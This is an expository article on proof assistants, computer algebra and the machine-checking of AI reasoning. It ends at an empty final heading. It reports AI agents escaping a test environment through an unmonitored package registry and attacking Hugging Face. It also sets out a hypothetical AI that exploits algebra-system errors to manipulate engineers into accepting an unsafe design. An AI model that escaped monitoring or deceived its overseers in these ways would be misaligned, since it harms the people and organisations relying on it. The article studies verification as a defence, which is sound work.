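# Theorem provers, computer algebra and the checking of powerful AI reasoning

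## Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant (an older name is interactive theorem prover) is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules. People write the statements and proofs in a formal language. The proof assistants that come up most often are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Computer algebra systems, by contrast, factorise polynomials, solve equations and work out integrals, and they normally return the answer without a proof.

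Both families are decades old, and neither began as a safety tool. They matter for AI safety because AI systems now produce mathematics and program code faster than people can review it, and because people may have good reason to doubt a very capable system's argument even when they have time to read it. People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) applies this to proofs that AI models write without supervision, where the reader has to rely on the checking program but can ignore how the model reasoned.

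Mathematicians and engineers had tried the method on hard cases long before that. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. It was first proved in 1976, when a computer worked through the many cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that Coq checks from start to end. In 2014, after more than a decade of work, a team under Thomas Hales completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. By 2010 the seL4 project had used Isabelle to prove that the entire core of an operating system meets its specification, under assumptions about the machine the system runs on (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, 2019).

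### Formal systems

Every proof assistant implements a formal system. The system has a language with an exact grammar, so a program can tell whether a string of symbols is a statement. Its axioms are statements accepted without proof. Its rules of inference determine how new statements may follow from earlier ones. For example, B follows from A and "A implies B". A formal proof is a finite list of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

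Checking such a proof requires no insight. A program goes down the list, compares each line with the axioms and the patterns of the rules, and stops at the first line that fits neither. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, date the idea to the early twentieth century. It was impractical for a long time, because a textbook proof leaves out most of its steps and few people would write them all out by hand. Proof assistants made it practical by filling in much of the detail. The formal language can also express more than simple mathematics. According to Avigad and colleagues, Lean's logic is slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which mathematicians commonly regard as the official foundation of their subject.

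### Finding a proof and checking one

An online collaboration that Bolan, Breitner and colleagues describe in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) makes the gap between finding and checking easy to see. Its subject is a set with one operation, ◇, which takes two elements and returns an element of the same set. Nobody assumes anything about ◇ except a single law. Suppose the law is

x ◇ x = y ◇ z, for all x, y and z.

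The law implies that x ◇ y = z ◇ w for all x, y, z and w. The proof replaces x ◇ y with x ◇ x, then replaces x ◇ x with z ◇ w. A program checks this proof by matching each replacement against the law, and it needs no information about who found the proof or how.

The project asked the same kind of question about every ordered pair of different laws in a list of 4,694 short ones, 22,028,942 questions in all. Garrett Birkhoff proved that whenever one law implies another, a finite chain of replacements leads from one side of the second law to the other. So a program that tries all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually find one if there is one. If there isn't, it will search forever. The general question is undecidable, which means that no program answers it correctly in every case. It follows that no program can compute, from the two laws alone, a limit on the size of the shortest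 proof, because it could then try every proof up to that size and safely answer no if none worked.

Even short laws can have consequences that are hard to prove. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) forces the set to have just one element, but all known proofs of this were found with a computer's help, and the project's members had to rework one before a human could read it.

For a false implication, the evidence is a counterexample, which is a multiplication table for ◇ that satisfies the first law but not the second. Participants searched all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables for sets of two to four elements, using 165 hours of processor time. They found 524 tables that together refute 13,632,566 implications, more than 96% of all the false ones. Each table has at most sixteen entries, and a computer can check whether it satisfies a law by trying every combination of elements. The hardest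 case in the project took several months of work, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. Checking a proof of that length takes longer, and a single step can require a heavy computation, but the checker doesn't have to guess any of the steps.

### A short proof in Lean

The following example adapts one from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the system's tutorial, with the names changed.

```lean
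theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, a and b, and assumes a proof of each, named ha and hb. The claim after the last colon is "a and b and a", which Lean reads as "a and (b and a)". The example is mathematically trivial, but it shows all the parts.

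The word `by` opens the tactic script, a sequence of commands called tactics that each build part of the proof. Lean keeps a list of goals, the propositions that still need proof, and each tactic changes the list. The rule `And.intro` makes a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B, so applying it splits the goal "A and B" into two goals. `exact` closes a goal by supplying a proof of exactly that proposition.

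| Line of the script | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | a, and b ∧ a |
| `exact ha` | b ∧ a |
| `apply And.intro` | b, and a |
| `exact hb` | a |
| `exact ha` | none |

What the script leaves behind is a proof term, the complete proof as a single expression in Lean's core language. Here it is

```lean
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩
```

This is a function that takes any two propositions, a and b, with a proof of each, and returns a package containing the proof of a, then the proof of b, then the proof of a again. The angle brackets abbreviate the two uses of `And.intro`. A shorter script, with two tactics instead of five, produces the same term.

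In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text, and a compiler checks that a program never puts text where a number belongs. Lean's logic also treats each proposition as a type and its proofs as the values of that type, which is how a proof can be a function. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the expected type.

The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, does that job. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide to writing a kernel, describes the procedure. The kernel confirms that the theorem's name is not already in use and that its statement is well formed. Then it works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement, allowing for computation, so that 2 + 2 and 4 count as the same thing. In the example, hb and ha together have the type b ∧ a, and adding ha in front gives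 the type a ∧ (b ∧ a), which matches the statement. The kernel therefore accepts the theorem, later proofs may use it, and two blue check marks appear beside it in the editor.

Suppose a faulty tactic had produced ⟨ha, ha, ha⟩. The kernel would compute its type, a ∧ (a ∧ a), which differs from the statement, and reject the term. The kernel does not use the script in this comparison. A tactic can therefore search a library, run for hours or contain mistakes without putting the result at risk, because the proof counts only if the kernel accepts the final term. ammkrn concludes that tactics do not need to be trusted at all.

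### Two designs for a small kernel

A kernel can be tiny compared with the software around it. *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (2021) puts the kernel of HOL Light at 396 lines of code. The full HOL Light distribution took up 84 megabytes in 2019, according to Paulson and colleagues, although much of the bulk in systems like this consists of proof libraries. Designers have found two ways to keep the kernel this small, which differ in what remains after checking.

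The LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) design came out of a shortage of memory. Robin Milner built the first LCF system at Stanford in 1972, and large proofs kept filling the machine's memory. The machine could address little more than one megabyte and served dozens of researchers, according to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022). In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. Michael Gordon, a designer of that system, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier steps to make room.

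With the proofs gone, Milner used the type system of a programming language, ML, to stop false statements from passing as theorems. A programmer in ML can declare an abstract type, a kind of data that only a fixed set of functions can create. Milner declared a type called `thm`, for theorem, and made the axioms and the rules of inference the only ways to create a value of it. For example, the rule CONJ is a function that takes a theorem φ and a theorem ψ and returns the theorem φ ∧ ψ, together with any assumptions the two depended on. Users can write any code on top of this, however complicated, but ML rejects any program that would create a theorem another way, so every value of type `thm` comes from a proof.

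Tactics began in this system, as ordinary code outside the kernel. An LCF tactic turns a goal into subgoals and returns a function that should build the desired theorem once the subgoals are proved. If the tactic's author made a mistake, that function may fail at the very end and leave the user without a theorem, which is annoying but harmless. *Computational Logic* (2017) points out the further drawback that a programmer has to implement every rule twice, once as a kernel function and once as a tactic.

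The other design is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The system stores the complete low-level proof so that a separate, simple program can recheck it later. The proof may take up several megabytes, but the checker stays small because it only has to apply the rules. People who distrust the original system can write their own checker, and then they need to trust only that program and the logic. The pure LCF design doesn't allow this because, as Paulson, who built Isabelle on LCF principles, grants, it produces no certificate for an outsider to check. He defends it on practical grounds, saying that proofs have grown as fast as computers have and that it is still easy to run out of memory.

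Isabelle and the HOL family (HOL4, HOL Light, ProofPower) follow the LCF design. Rocq and Lean store proof terms and so meet de Bruijn's criterion, and Lean can export its proofs to a file that independently written checkers read. Publications apply these labels differently, however. *QED at Large* (2020) counts Lean in the LCF family, and Paulson and colleagues list Coq (now Rocq) among the descendants of Edinburgh LCF, while *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) applies de Bruijn's name to any system with a small kernel, including HOL Light. Each usage has some basis, since Rocq and Lean took tactics from LCF but kept proof terms. The survey also lists PVS, Mizar and ACL2 among the systems without a small kernel, whose users have to trust the whole program.

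A stored proof is useful when the proof comes from an AI that nobody trusts, because recipients can run the proof object alone through one or more checkers of their choice, which gives some protection against the rare errors in kernels. Neither design addresses the script that people actually write. Paulson thinks this leaves a gap, and he wants scripts to be readable as well, partly for mathematicians to whom a kernel means nothing and partly because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition.

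### Provers, solvers and computer algebra

Several other tools are easy to confuse with proof assistants. An automatic prover takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof without step-by-step guidance. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and determines whether some choice of values makes it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain integers, arrays or other kinds of data. A computer algebra system computes answers from symbolic expressions, and occasionally gives a wrong answer that looks no different from a correct one.

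People combine these tools with proof assistants, using the tools to find proofs and the assistants to check them. Isabelle has a component called Sledgehammer that passes a goal to automatic provers and SMT solvers, then reconstructs whatever they find as an Isabelle proof. SMTCoq, a similar link for Coq, requires the solver to supply a certificate, which is extra data that Coq can check. In the Equational Theories Project, automatic provers found many of the implications, and a program written for the purpose translated their output into Lean. An error in the search only wastes time, because the proof assistant checks the result. *ProofSketcher* (2026) uses a language model in the same way. The model writes an outline of a proof, and the kernel expands it into separate claims that need proof. Only the kernel and the certificate checkers have to be right.

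## What a checked proof guarantees and what it assumes

When a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions the proof uses. This guarantee covers only the formal symbols, so people who want to rely on it for a real system also have to show that the statement and its assumptions describe that system.

A toy program shows what the rest consists of. The program stores one whole number, x, which starts at 0. Every input adds an even number to x, positive or negative, and the bad event is x = 7. The program can never reach 7, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose Lean has accepted that proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) names four conditions that must hold before Lean's acceptance shows that the deployed system is safe, and all four could fail even for this program.

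| Condition | How it could fail for the toy program |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | A bug makes the kernel accept an expression that isn't a proof |
| The theory is consistent | The axioms contradict each other, so every statement has a proof, including this one |
| The definitions have their intended meaning | The engineers wanted x to stay below 7, but the formal statement only excludes x = 7 |
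| The model fits the deployed system | Another program on the same computer can overwrite x |

The proof depends on these conditions but can't establish any of them. Soundness and consistency are at least mathematical claims, which people can try to prove by other means. For the rest, someone has to compare the formal definitions with what they were intended to mean, and the model with the actual machine. The condition about deployment doesn't apply to pure mathematics, such as a theorem about prime numbers, but it matters a great deal in security, because an adversary will look for places where the model and the system differ.

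The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* divides up the assumptions differently. It lists five that remain after the strictest check Lean's developers recommend: Lean's logic is sound, the checking programs don't all share a bug, the sandbox isolating the untrusted code is secure, the software connecting these parts works, and a person wrote down the right statement. This list is more useful to someone who is about to run a check. Because it covers theorems in general, it leaves out the assumption that the model matches the world, which has to be included for a safety claim.

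### One case and every case

"The program can reach 7" is an existential claim. It means that some list of inputs leads to x = 7, and anyone who found such a list could prove the claim by running the program on it. "The program never reaches 7" is a universal claim about every possible list of inputs, so even a million runs would not prove it.

Logicians write Σ₁ for the existential kind and Π₁ for the universal kind. Both start from a relation R(a, w) that a program can check in finite time, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. A Σ₁ statement has the form "there is a w such that R(a, w)", and a w that passes the check is called a witness. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every w, R(a, w)". Σ stands for sum, because "there is" works like an endless "or", and Π stands for product, because "for every" works like an endless "and".

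To put safety in this form, Kang and Kim use a relation Viol(P, i, s), which holds if program P, run on input i for s steps, has produced a violation. The limit on steps makes the relation checkable, since a computer can run P for s steps and look. The two claims are then

P is unsafe: there are i and s such that Viol(P, i, s).

P is safe: for all i and s, not Viol(P, i, s).

This covers safety properties, which claim that a stated bad event never happens. If such a claim is false, a finite run shows it, because the bad event occurs at some definite step. "The program eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because no finite run can refute it. A user who has waited an hour can't tell whether the answer would have come in another minute.

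The claim that a statement has a proof is existential, so a single proof establishes it. An AI system that looks for proofs therefore does the same kind of work as one that looks for exploits, inputs that make a system do something it must never do. Kang and Kim draw this comparison between two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. In both cases a model proposed candidates and a program tested each one. The attackers needed only one exploit and the mathematicians only one proof for each theorem, but the test environment's defenders needed there to be no exploit at all. Unsuccessful searches also have different consequences, since a mathematician who finds no proof has lost some computing time, while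 a defender whose tests find no exploit may go on to rely on the system.

Kang and Kim call a claim assured only if someone has derived it in a consistent system fixed beforehand, and they don't allow degrees of assurance. By that standard, passing every test gives no assurance about the next input. This is stricter than ordinary engineering practice, and arguably too strict, since passing a million randomly chosen tests is good evidence about further inputs chosen the same way. It is much weaker evidence about inputs chosen by an attacker, who will look for cases the tests missed.

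### How a finite proof covers every run

The proof for the toy program uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the bad event. The invariant is "x is even", and it takes three checks:

1. At the start x is 0, which is even.
2. If x is even before a step, it is even afterwards, because the sum of two even numbers is even.
3. If x is even, x is not 7.

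It follows by induction that x is even after any number of inputs. Each check covers one state or one step, so the proof is short even though the runs never end.

Someone has to choose the invariant well. "x is not 7" is true in every run of the program, but it fails the second check, which covers every state in which the proposed property holds, including states the program never reaches. One of these is x = 5, and adding 2 gives 7. "x is even" works because it is a stronger property that also rules out 5. For real software, finding a property that is strong enough to stay true after each step and still true of the program can take a lot of effort. An AI can do this part without anybody having to trust it, since a wrong invariant fails one of the three checks.

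Checking every case also counts as a proof when the number of cases is finite. If the toy program accepted exactly three inputs, each an even number from −10 to 10, there would be 11³ = 1,331 possible runs, and trying them all would settle the question. In principle, the same is true of every real computer, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that nobody could carry out the check. Even 1,000 bits, about as much as a text message, allow more than 10³⁰⁰ states.

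### A better guesser in front of the checker

Kang and Kim prove that an AI model cannot in general replace invariants, provided the model is itself a computer program. Even if it has learned from every known exploit, its failure to find one in a new program doesn't guarantee that there is none.

In their set-up, a proposer generates candidate answers to a problem and a checker tests them in turn. The procedure answers yes at the first success, and no if a fixed budget of attempts runs out. The budget may vary from problem to problem, as long as a program can compute it. A yes is always correct, because the checker has confirmed a witness. But if the underlying question is undecidable, the procedure must wrongly answer no in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many, a program could correct them using a table and so decide the question, which is impossible. The argument doesn't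 depend on how the proposer works, so it applies equally to a model trained on every proof ever written and to a program that lists all candidates in order.

Without a budget, a proposer that eventually tries every candidate will never stop if there is nothing to find, like the exhaustive proof search in the previous section.

The theorem rules out treating a failed search as proof for programs in general, no matter how strong the searcher is. Still, a better proposer finds more exploits and proofs in the same time, and the infinitely many mistakes might all concern programs that nobody would ever write.

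### Whether undecidability rules out safety proofs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this result to argue that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible. They reason that containment would require a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R, given data D, would harm humans. For any program T and input I, they construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

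The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but it shows only that no single algorithm handles every case, as they say themselves. It leaves open whether people can prove a particular program safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this with ordinary mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The toy program is another example of a particular case that can be proved without a general procedure.

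Alfonseca and colleagues foresee this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They regard formal verification as useless at that scale because it works only for restricted classes of programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

The assumption wouldn't settle the matter even if it were true. We can change the toy program so that each input is a program, in any language and of any length. The machine runs that program and adds 2n to x if the program halts with a whole number n as its result. This machine can simulate any program, and nobody has a general method for predicting the value of x. The same three checks still prove that x is always even, and therefore never 7. The HaltHarm construction doesn't apply here because it needs a harmful routine that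 can run after the simulation, and no simulated program has access to one.

Real harm is much harder to specify and confine than an odd number. Kang and Kim add that such a barrier controls only what passes through it. In July the agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and the monitoring did not cover that route. The claim that every way out passes through the monitor is also universal, and if nobody can list all the ways out, it needs its own proof.

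Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the practical difficulty, but the example has since become evidence against their point. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its number of states measures the size of its rule table. The fifth busy beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a five-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. When Alfonseca and colleagues published, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved in Coq that S(5) = 47,176,870.

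Their proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since no method works for all machines, the collaborators wrote many, each for a large family. Almost all of these methods look for an invariant, which is a set of configurations that includes every one the machine visits, that no step leads out of, and that contains no halting configuration. No general method worked for thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

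This is good evidence that people can settle a vast number of particular cases without a universal method, but it also shows that tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Blanchard and colleagues believe that the behaviour of some machines with only six states is mathematically hard. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

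Unlike busy beaver researchers, who cannot choose which machines they study, engineers can choose what to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment, and propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proven aligned. Kang and Kim likewise want a system that contains an agent to be proven safe before deployment. Undecidability is no objection to either plan, but both face practical obstacles. As CSER concedes, a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to predict.

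### Consistency and Gödel's second theorem

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. To trust a proof of a safety property, we only need the theory to be consistent. Suppose that a theory T proves that the toy program never reaches 7, but this is false. Then some finite list of inputs, say three of them, takes x to 7. T includes basic arithmetic, so it can also prove that x reaches 7 by working through the three additions, which makes T inconsistent. Kang and Kim give the argument for any program. Whenever Viol(P, i, s) is true, T can prove it by retracing the run, so a consistent theory never proves an unsafe program safe.

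For other claims, such as that a program will finish or will answer every request, a proof in a consistent theory isn't enough. The theory must also prove only true claims of that form. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory including the axiom of choice, with an added axiom stating that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, but it proves the false claim that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one and halt.

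"T is consistent" is itself a universal claim, because it means that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this claim if T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. T's inability to prove its own consistency matters little for trust, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be poor evidence anyway.

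Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state Turing machine that illustrates the theorem. It goes through the proofs in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does.

Every theory covered by Gödel's theorem has gaps like this. Suppose a consistent theory proved the safety of every safe program. Then anyone could decide whether a program is safe by searching for a violation and a proof of safety side by side, because exactly one search would succeed. Since the question is undecidable, some safe programs have no safety proof in the theory. An engineer trying to verify such a program would have to change it or adopt stronger axioms.

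A safety proof therefore always leaves one universal claim unproved, the consistency of T. Kang and Kim consider this a good exchange. Each new program brings a new claim that only its own tests support, whereas all proofs in T rely on the same consistency claim, which logicians have studied for a century. The limit causes more trouble when a system has to trust its successor's proofs, where a related result, Löb's theorem, applies.

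### What Lean's logic assumes

Lean's mathematics uses three standard axioms. Leaving out some technical detail, they are

```lean
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
```

`propext`, propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without giving a method for finding it. `Quot.sound` makes related things equal in a quotient, a type built to treat them as the same. For example, it lets 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. Lean derives the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false, from its axioms.

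The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, including those used by earlier theorems it depends on. For the `sandwich` theorem in the previous section, the list is empty. If the list contains `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is unfinished. If it contains an unfamiliar name, the theorem can be trusted only as far as that extra assumption. *Adversarial inputs*, a page of ammkrn's guide to kernels, explains that if a user allows only the three standard axioms, a correct checker should never accept a proof of `False`, the proposition from which everything follows. Definitions written to mislead a human reader can still get through.

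Lean assumes more than its three axioms. In *What can we prove*, Boldt (2025) asked on Lean's public forum which theorems about whole numbers the system can prove. Another user, David Sampson, pointed out that Lean's type rules contain much that other systems state as axioms. For instance, the definition of the natural numbers already provides zero and a successor for every number. Carneiro (2025), in a talk on Lean's type theory, separates the axioms from such rules. One of these rules is proof irrelevance, which makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal.

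Logicians measure the strength of these assumptions by comparing them with set theory. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed between them that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove they exist. Any single Lean proof needs only finitely many of them. According to *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), adding excluded middle to the type theory that Lean builds on is enough to prove ZF consistent, so the theory can go beyond ZF without the axiom of choice.

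Equiconsistent theories don't always prove the same statements. ZFC, for example, is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. The second theory proves that the search for a contradiction in ZFC will halt, but that is no reason to believe it will. Bresolin and Mamino ask what a mathematician should make of a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The conjecture has the form "for every number there is a larger pair", so a Lean proof and Lean's consistency wouldn't be enough to show that it is true.

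Bresolin and Mamino close this gap for second-order arithmetic, the language of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A statement in that language has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals. The result depends on translating the statement as users of each system naturally would, with Lean's own type of natural numbers in Lean and the usual set-theoretic numbers in ZFC. They have checked part of the argument in Lean. Second-order arithmetic can't express claims about all functions on the real numbers, but it can easily express "program P never produces a violation". Someone who accepts those set-theoretic axioms can therefore accept a Lean proof of such a claim without also having to trust type theory.

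## Computer algebra and how its answers can be checked

Computer algebra systems normally return answers without proofs, so a theorem prover's kernel has nothing to check, and users need another way to catch the occasional wrong answer. The best-known commercial systems are Mathematica and Maple, and SageMath is a free alternative.

### Where the errors come from

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes a computer algebra system as a large collection of algorithms behind a common interface. The algorithms don't all interpret expressions in precisely the same way, and errors arise where one passes its result to another.

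The equation (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 has no solution. At x = 1 the left side is 0/0, which has no value, and everywhere else it equals x − 1, which isn't zero. But a system that simplifies before it solves will cancel the common factor, get x − 1 = 0 and return x = 1. The simplifier treats the left side as a fraction of polynomials, for which cancelling is correct. Solving the equation, however, means finding the numbers x at which the left side is zero, and cancelling loses the condition x ≠ 1. Sarma and Hay show a computer algebra system making this mistake.

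Their other example is the integral of xⁿ, for which the systems return xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This formula is correct for every n except −1, where it divides by zero. A user who sets n = −1 before integrating gets the right answer, ln x (for positive x), but one who integrates first and then sets n = −1 gets a meaningless expression. The specialisation problem is that evaluating an expression and then substituting a value into it can give a different result from substituting first.

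Some errors are harder to notice than division by zero. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk give an example in Maple, the integral of exp(−(x − t)²)/√x from 0 to infinity. Maple's general formula gives 0.41 at t = 1, but numerical integration with t = 1 from the start gives the correct value, 1.97. They add that all the major systems make errors like this.

### Wrong determinants

Computer algebra systems can give wrong answers even in calculations with whole numbers, which involve no rounding and no undefined points. Durán, Pérez and Varona describe an example in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014). They were looking for counterexamples to some conjectures about determinants (a determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix). One of them found several with Mathematica, but a colleague who used Maple found that they weren't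 counterexamples. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem proved in 1961, and gave different outputs for the same input.

To isolate the fault, the three mathematicians generated random 14 × 14 matrices of whole numbers, multiplied the columns by powers of ten between 10¹²³ and 10¹⁴¹², and added small random numbers. Mathematica computed the determinant of one such matrix twice, giving about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the first time and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the second. Their preprint, *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), reports that Maple and SageMath both gave 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's answers therefore had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

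They reported the bug in October 2013. Versions 8 and 9 had it, but versions 6 and 7 seemed free of it. Version 10, released in June 2014, handled the random matrices correctly but still failed on others. Later that year, Daniel Lichtblau, who works on Mathematica, explained the cause in a discussion of the article on the company's forum. The first error was a typing mistake, which the developers corrected in version 10.0.0. It had hidden a deeper fault, which they learned of in August 2014 and corrected in 10.0.2. Earlier versions were unaffected because they used a slower, simpler method.

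In the same discussion, a user got what appeared to be the correct determinant from a faulty version by inverting the matrix and dividing 1 by the determinant of the inverse. The same system therefore gave different values for the determinant depending on how it was calculated.

Durán and colleagues complain that commercial systems are black boxes. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016), in *Beyond the black box*, respond by describing a bug in SageMath, whose code is open. SageMath 5.6 never finished computing the determinants of whole-number matrices with 51 to 63 rows. Its method computed the determinant's remainder after division by each of several large primes. A recent change elsewhere in the matrix code had made the routine for large primes call the whole-number routine, which already called the routine for large primes, so the two called each other endlessly. Demeyer corrected this, and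 another developer approved the correction two days after the bug report. The open code made the repair quick, but the bug, much like the cancelled fraction, came from a mismatch between two parts of the system.

SageMath now also tests that det(A²) = det(A)² for a random matrix A. The test is sensible but weak, because a routine that returned 1 for every matrix would pass it.

Durán and colleagues advise anyone who can't easily verify an answer to compute it with at least two systems. This would have caught the determinant errors, but not the error in another of their examples, the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| over the square where x and y run from 0 to 1. Mathematica and Maple both returned 0, although the integrand is positive almost everywhere. The correct value is 4/π.

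### Sarma and Hay's proposal

Sarma and Hay connect these faults with AI safety, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Most discussion of oracles concerns superintelligent ones, but Sarma and Hay also use the word for a more modest component that a larger AI system queries about one subject. They regard computer algebra systems as early, primitive oracles for mathematics.

Sarma and Hay considered other candidates, such as IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, and the fact panels in search engines. They saw little point in a rigorous safety analysis of any of these systems, because they were built so differently and their technology was changing so fast. They expected computer algebra to last for decades, to benefit from machine learning without being replaced by it, and to become a useful part of more general AI systems.

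An error that does little harm in a calculator could then become dangerous. A capable AI might exploit weaknesses in its mathematical component to manipulate its users by giving them answers that are hard to verify and serve a plan they don't know about. Sarma and Hay also worry about accidents, in which an error early in a long calculation spreads to everything after it. They admit their argument is highly schematic. They propose robust components as a supplement to methods for controlling the AI as a whole, so that the AI has fewer loopholes to exploit.

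The double integral suggests how such an exploit might work. Suppose an AI wants engineers to accept an unsafe design, and arranges the safety calculation so that the size of some risk depends on an integral of this type. An engineer who repeated the calculation in Mathematica and then in Maple would have got 0 both times. Comparing two systems works well against accidental errors because independent programmers seldom make the same mistake on the same input, but an adversary can search for the inputs on which they did. This example is hypothetical, and Sarma and Hay report no real case.

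They mainly recommend joining computer algebra systems to proof assistants, and suggest linking the Wolfram Language, on which Mathematica runs, with Coq, Lean or one of the HOL systems. In the meantime, they suggest some steps that would take less work. Experts could list the known weaknesses of each algorithm, and libraries of formal proofs could mark every step that came from an algebra system with a rough degree of confidence, lower for a step early in the calculation and higher if two independently built systems agreed. They say students could start much of this work at once, such as finding out which algorithms people use most and estimating how much work verified versions would take.

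### Four ways to join the two kinds of system

Sarma and Hay sort the existing attempts into four groups, using Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's classification. The groups differ mainly in how much they add to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the result to be believed.

| Way of joining them | Examples | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A prover built on top of an algebra system | Analytica, Theorema | The prover and the whole algebra system |
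| A common language for exchanging expressions | OpenMath, MathML | The translation, and whichever system did the calculation |
| A direct link between two particular systems | Isabelle with Maple, Lean with Mathematica | The algebra system as well, unless the prover checks its answers |
| An algebra system built inside a proof assistant | HOLCAS, inside HOL Light | The proof assistant |

The last arrangement is the safest, since HOL Light proves every simplification that HOLCAS makes. But someone would have to redo the many hundreds of person-years of work in existing algebra systems.

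A direct link is much cheaper, and Sarma and Hay describe one between Isabelle and Maple that proved n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle handled the induction. At n = 5 the two sides are equal. For the next step, suppose that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ. Maple expands (n + 1)⁵ into

n⁵ + 5n⁴ + 10n³ + 10n² + 5n + 1.

Since n is at least 5, 5n⁴ is at most n⁵ and the remaining terms add up to less than half of n⁵. The total is therefore below 2.5n⁵, which is less than 5 × 5ⁿ = 5ⁿ⁺¹. According to Sarma and Hay, neither system could have proved this alone, because Maple can't do induction of this kind and Isabelle was weak at simplifying expressions.

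The finished proof depends on Maple's expansion. The prover's designers can accept such answers outright, accept them and label the resulting theorem, or have the prover check them. Adams and colleagues (2001) linked the systems in the other direction, so that people who work mainly in the algebra system could use a prover. The prover either verifies the side conditions that a symbolic calculation leaves unstated, such as x ≠ 1 in the cancelled fraction, or flags an error.

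### Finding an answer and checking it

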